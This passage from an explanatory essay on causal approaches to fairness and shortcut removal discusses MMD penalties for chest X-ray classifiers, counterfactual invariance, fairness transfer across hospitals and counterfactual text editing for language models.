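Surprisingly, M-MMD, which targets independence, came closer to equalized odds than C-MMD, which targets separation. This may be partly because M-MMD's scores barely vary. For a separated predictor, the DP violation in this data is 0.75 times the difference between the average scores of sick and healthy patients. WM-MMD is nearly separated and has a DP violation of 0.06, so its difference must be about 0.08, or between 0.05 and 0.11 after allowing for its EO violation. By the same arithmetic, M-MMD's difference is below 0.07, so both models give sick patients only slightly higher scores than healthy ones.

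A model that gives everyone the same score would have zeros in all three columns, so the table doesn't show that WM-MMD is useful. Evidence for that has to come from its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients and doesn't depend on how close together the scores are. The scores might be narrow because the penalty is very strong (the smallest α Makar and D'Amour tried was 1,000), or because pneumonia might be hard to detect in these images without using information about the patient's sex.

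To explain why C-MMD did worse than WM-MMD, Makar and D'Amour compare the MMD within each label class on training, validation and test data. WM-MMD's training estimate predicts the test value better, and its MMDs for the sick and healthy classes are more similar. They take this as a sign that splitting small batches made C-MMD's estimates unreliable. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that WM-MMD may be the better option if C-MMD's penalty differs greatly between training and validation data, and that C-MMD may be better if the two values are similar.

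Splitting is a plausible cause, but the two methods also differ in their loss. C-MMD keeps the ordinary loss, which rewards the shortcut throughout training, so only the penalty discourages it. WM-MMD also reweights the loss, which removes most of the reward. None of the four models combines a weighted loss with the conditional penalty, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The standard deviations also don't measure how much a model would change with retraining, because they come from resampling the test set. Makar and D'Amour tried nine settings for each penalty and three for the DNN. That adds up to 30, which is the total number of models they report training, so they evidently trained each setting once. The large gap between the DNN and WM-MMD would probably remain after retraining, but smaller differences might not.

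### The weighted method beyond this experiment

Makar and D'Amour used code that Makar and colleagues released with their paper for the 2022 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS). In that paper too, penalties based on the causal graph produced models that performed well under distribution shift. But the two papers share two authors as well as code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by another group would be.

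The X-ray experiment involves a single shortcut, a binary attribute that the developers know in advance. When the shortcuts are unknown, *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification and Removal* proposes finding the relevant ones first and then training a model to avoid them. For attributes with many values, such as age, *DISCO* (2025) offers a penalty that doesn't require sorting patients into two groups. It is based on conditional distance correlation, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other once a third is fixed.

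## What changes when the causal assumptions change

### When the input causes the label

The unweighted marginal penalty, which enforces independence, gave the X-ray classifier a reversed dependence on sex. On other data the same penalty can be the right choice. Veitch and colleagues work out when, starting from a strict requirement they call counterfactual invariance. Write X(v) for the input that would have arisen if the attribute had been v and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

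f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for all values v and v′

Nobody observes both versions of the same input, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences of counterfactual invariance that can be checked in ordinary data. In the anti-causal graph, counterfactual invariance implies separation. It implies independence instead if the input causes the label and the label and attribute are correlated only because they share a common cause.

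Their example is predicting whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful. Shoppers vote after reading, so the text causes the label, and the attribute to ignore is the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Suppose that book reviews are unusually positive and that book buyers give more helpful votes. Positive reviews then get more votes, even though praise doesn't cause votes. Some features of a review, such as how clearly it is written, don't depend on sentiment. Clarity is connected to sentiment only through the votes, which are a common effect of clarity and product type, so clarity and sentiment are uncorrelated overall. A predictor based on clarity therefore has the same distribution of scores for positive and negative reviews. But it violates separation, because clarity and sentiment are correlated among reviews with many votes. A muddled review with many votes was probably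 about a book, and book reviews tend to be positive.

The answer changes when the correlation comes from selection. If product type plays no role, but a website archives only reviews that are popular or positive, the archiving rule links votes to sentiment. A predictor based on clarity now satisfies separation. So when the input causes the label, we need to know the source of the correlation as well as the direction of causation, while in the anti-causal graph the source doesn't matter.

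Veitch and colleagues tested these pairings by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. In one anti-causal dataset, they changed the spelling of common words such as "the" to correlate with the star rating, then switched the spellings at test time. With the conditional penalty, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed. With the marginal penalty, at least 2.8% changed, and strong versions of it badly reduced accuracy. On a second anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty. On the helpfulness task, where the text causes the label, the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy under shift. Veitch and colleagues set the strength of each correlation themselves, so these results support the theory but don't show how often real datasets fit either graph.

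### Avoiding counterfactuals about sex and race

Makar and D'Amour use risk invariance, a weaker requirement, partly because counterfactuals about protected attributes are hard to define. For example, what a woman's X-ray would look like if she were a man depends on whether she keeps her height, her job and her smoking history. Risk invariance avoids this problem because it only involves comparing populations with different mixes of women and men.

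Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, illustrate the difficulty with Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whose risk of reoffending a court wants to assess. A White counterpart of Bob might have White parents, or Bob's own parents might have been born White, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighborhood. They don't resolve this. They keep the counterfactual definition because it matches common intuitions and legal standards, and ask which group criterion is equivalent to it. Their answer depends on how the bias entered the data:

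- **Measurement error:** the recorded label differs from the true one in a way that depends on the group. For example, police may record more of one race's crimes although race doesn't affect who commits them. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
- **Selection on the label:** entry into the data depends on the label and the group. For example, sick people and wealthier people may be more likely to have lab tests. The equivalent criterion is equalized odds.
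- **Selection on predictors:** entry depends on the inputs and the group, as when a bank has repayment records only for people whose finances and background led them to it. The equivalent criterion is calibration, their name for sufficiency.

"Equivalent" is a stronger claim than Veitch and colleagues had made, since they treated the group criterion as necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Anthis and Veitch derive sufficiency by assuming faithfulness, which rules out independence that arises because separate effects cancel. This seems a safer assumption about nature than about a trained network. A penalty rewards any way of matching the groups, including cancellation, and the M-MMD model in the X-ray experiment used sex to offset a real difference in disease rates.

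They tested the idea on the Adult dataset, which contains census records for predicting income. They invented a protected attribute, assigned each of its two values to half the records, and made it affect the inputs by changing the recorded race to "Other" for 80% of one group. They then added each kind of bias in turn and trained an ordinary predictor on the inputs and the attribute. To get a counterfactually fair prediction, they ran this predictor once with each value of the attribute and averaged the results, weighting by group size.

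| Bias added | Matching criterion | Fair predictor's violation | Ordinary accuracy on unbiased data | Fair accuracy on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Demographic parity | 0.0005 | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on label | Equalized odds | 0.002 | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | Calibration | 0.004 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The fair predictor violated the criteria that didn't match by 0.08 to 0.82, so the pairing clearly holds here. The accuracy gains are small. Under measurement error, the fair predictor's accuracy also stays well below the 86.7% of a model trained on unbiased data, and the theory doesn't guarantee anything better in that case. The graphs were correct by construction because the attribute and the biases were simulated.

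### When the group changes how the condition looks

In Makar and D'Amour's own example of a failed assumption, age changes how a condition looks on a heart tracing, or electrocardiogram (ECG). Proposition 1 still holds because its proof never uses X*, but Proposition 2 fails because no part of the ECG both carries all the information about the condition and looks the same at every age.

In an invented example, a certain wave appears in 80% of sick adults and 20% of healthy adults, but in 60% of sick children and 40% of healthy children, and the tracing also reveals age. On P°, with 30% of each age group sick, the best predictor gives adults a 0.63 probability of disease if they have the wave and 0.10 if they don't. It gives children 0.39 and 0.22. Its average prediction is 0.52 for sick adults and 0.32 for sick children, so it fails separation. It isn't risk invariant either, since its average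 loss is 0.83 on sick adults and 1.16 on sick children. Any predictor that satisfies separation does worse than this one on P°, even though age and disease are unrelated there, so the argument that separation doesn't worsen predictions once the shortcut is gone no longer works.

Veitch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for counterfactual invariance. Counterfactual invariance still implies separation when the label and attribute interact, but the best invariant predictor is no longer guaranteed to have the lowest worst-case risk. It does not use features that both the label and the attribute influence, even when those features would help in every environment.

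Interactions can come from the timing of diagnosis as well as from anatomy. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* describes a "presentation disparity" in chest X-rays, where doctors diagnose one group later, so the same disease looks more severe in that group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* gives the example of ultrasound referral policies that differ by location, so patients in different places are scanned at different stages of disease. Even if pneumonia and sex interact little in the anatomy, as Makar and D'Amour judge, they could still interact at a hospital that tends to scan women later.

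### Artifact or stable fact?

Even with the right graph, someone has to decide whether the link between group and label will last. If it does, the poor calibration of f* within each sex becomes a real problem. When a scan is equally likely in sick and healthy patients, f* assigns it the overall probability of illness, 0.30, although 79% of women and 4.5% of men with such a scan are sick in the running example's training data.

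A clinic that treats everyone with a score above 0.5 would send home women who are very probably sick. On scans like this one, predicting each sex's own rate would give an average loss of about 0.29, compared with 0.61 for f*.

Some differences between groups persist. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) points out that breast cancer is more common in women than in men, so it seems undesirable for a classifier to predict it at the same rate in both. This is an objection to independence, but separation has a related problem, because f* would give a man and a woman with the same ambiguous scan the same score. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) also accepts that some differences in prevalence may not be unfair.

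*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning* notes that a difference in recorded prevalence can reflect a mix of physiology, demographics and past inequalities in healthcare. More data of the same kind won't separate these causes because, according to the *Primer*, it is always possible to construct opposing causal models that fit the same training data but disagree about whether a given model is appropriate.

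Pfohl and colleagues analyze the case where the difference is real and the training data represent the population that will use the model. They draw graphs for several ways groups can differ and ask which fairness criteria the best predictor must satisfy. The table shows their results for a group-blind predictor, which doesn't take the group as an input.

| Graph | What differs between groups | Guaranteed for the best group-blind predictor |
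|---|---|---|
| Input causes label: covariate shift | P(X) | Sufficiency |
| Input causes label: outcome shift | P(Y \| X) | Neither |
| Label causes input: label shift | P(Y) | Separation |
| Label causes input: presentation shift | P(X \| Y) | Neither |

If both differences occur together in either direction, neither criterion is guaranteed. If the predictor takes the group as an input, even label shift no longer guarantees separation.

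This result is consistent with Makar and D'Amour's, but there is a disagreement about which population the predictor should be best for. Chest X-rays show sex, so P(X | Y) differs between women and men, and the label-shift assumption fails for the full image. The best predictor from the full image is therefore not guaranteed to satisfy separation, as Makar and D'Amour also found. X* has the same distribution for women and men with the same label, so the assumption holds for a predictor that uses only X*.

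The label-shift simulation of Pfohl and colleagues closely resembles the running example. It has two equally large groups, and 50% of one group and 10% of the other have the label. A single measurement averages 1 for people with the label and −1 for people without it, so a reading of 0 gives no information about the label. At that reading, the ideal group-blind prediction is again 0.30, although the true rates are 50% and 10%. The researchers trained models on 50,000 simulated cases per setting. Group-blind models were miscalibrated within groups in this setting and in every other setting where the group carried information about the label that the input did not. Adding the group as an input fixed the calibration and generally improved the loss.

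They also used California census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether people with low incomes had public health insurance, with race and ethnicity as the groups. Knowing the group improved insurance predictions for nearly every group, and the improvements were smaller for income. Miscalibration appeared minor in both tasks, so ignoring the group may do much less harm in practice than in the running example, where the skew is extreme. However, these tests had no distribution shift, so they can't measure how much the group-blind models might benefit from stability.

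Pfohl and colleagues suggest a check that could help someone choose between the graphs. It compares a model's performance on one group with its performance on the whole population, reweighted to have that group's mix of labels. In their simulations, reweighting removed the performance gap only under label shift, and only for group-blind models. A gap that remains is a reason to doubt that the groups differ only in how common the label is.

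Which view is better depends on where the skew came from. Makar and D'Amour produced theirs by discarding healthy women, so a model that relies on it is wrong about other hospitals. If women in a region really do get a disease more often, the case for using that fact is strong. Pfohl and colleagues' analysis assumes that predicting accurately for every group serves fairness, but they warn against taking this for granted.

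### Shifts between real hospitals

Both views assume that the shift is either absent or confined to P(V | Y). *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, including D'Amour, 2022) examines what changes between clinical datasets. Its method tests each variable separately. It reweights the data so that the variable's causes have the same distribution in both datasets, then checks whether the variable's distribution still differs.

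They trained a skin-condition classifier on about 12,000 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American data and 12.86 on the Colombian data. The Colombian patients were older. The frequency of several conditions differed even after the researchers accounted for age and sex, and the images differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. This last difference violates Proposition 1's assumption that P(X | Y, V) stays the same, so a model that satisfied separation in the United States would have no guarantee in Colombia.

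In the second case, Schrouff and colleagues used intensive-care records to predict stays longer than three days, training on general units and testing on cardiac units. When they adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups, the violation fell almost to zero in the general units but rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units.

This isn't a counterexample to Makar and D'Amour, since the reason for admission affects nearly everything in the records and the shift is far outside their family. But it is the best evidence here about how often that family describes real deployments, and both cases fell outside it. They were chosen because fairness had failed to transfer, so the true proportion of cases outside the family is probably lower. A hospital with some data from its deployment site could run the same tests before deploying, although they can easily miss a real change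 if the sample is small.

### Editing the shortcut out of text

Four years after the X-ray paper, Makar returned to the same graph and shift family for large language models in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026). The method changes the input without changing the trained model. An editor rewrites each text once for every value of the shortcut, the model makes a prediction for each version, and the final answer is a weighted average of these predictions. Anthis and Veitch used similar averaging, but here the attribute is inside the text.

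With the right weights the average equals f*. Those weights are the training probabilities of each shortcut value given the label-relevant content, and they are usually unknown. Matton and colleagues estimate them from how probable the model finds each edited text, or use equal weights when three checks suggest that the estimates are unreliable. Equal weights distort the probabilities but preserve the ranking of f*, for a reason that also helps with the calibration problem above. If the model matches the training distribution, its prediction on a version with shortcut value s satisfies

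log-odds of the prediction = log-odds of f* + log [P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0)]

The last term doesn't depend on the rest of the text. In the running example it is log 9 for women and −log 9 for men, which changes a score of 0.30 to 0.79 for women and 0.045 for men. So a hospital could recover calibrated predictions for each sex if it has f*, records each patient's sex and knows its own values of P(V | Y), but those predictions would no longer satisfy separation.

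The experiments used six open-weight models with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. One task was to judge whether a solution to a math problem was correct, with a user's opinion of it attached. The other was to decide whether a short biography described an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. In training, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the opinion that they were incorrect, and 95% of the attorneys were men. The test data reversed these patterns. The figures below are average AUROCs for models fine-tuned on all tokens, which trained them to predict the input text as well as the answer.

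| Task and test data | Without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| Math, shortcut reversed | 0.062 | 0.725 |
| Math, shortcut as in training | 0.961 | 0.725 |
| Occupation, shortcut reversed | 0.271 | 0.930 |
| Occupation, shortcut as in training | 0.988 | 0.921 |

An AUROC of 0.062 means that the unedited models almost always ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one. The edits fixed this but considerably reduced performance on the math task when the shortcut still held, the same trade-off as for the X-rays.

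The approach depends on an editor that can change the shortcut without changing the label-relevant content. This is trivial for math, because the opinion is a separate sentence. For biographies, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and Claude Sonnet checked the result. A biography that mentions leading a women's bar association would be harder to edit because, as in the ECG problem, the same phrase is evidence of both gender and occupation. The paralegal test set included only biographies that the editor could successfully rewrite for both genders, so the occupation results may be somewhat optimistic.

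Matton and colleagues measure accuracy, AUROC, cross-entropy and calibration error, but no fairness criterion. In theory, a perfect editor combined with equal weights gives a score that depends only on label-relevant content and so satisfies separation under their graph. In practice, the occupation AUROC varied slightly, from 0.921 to 0.930, across test sets that contained the same biographies with different genders, so some trace of the observed gender may survive the editing. Comparing the scores of male and female attorneys, and of male and female paralegals, would test this directly.
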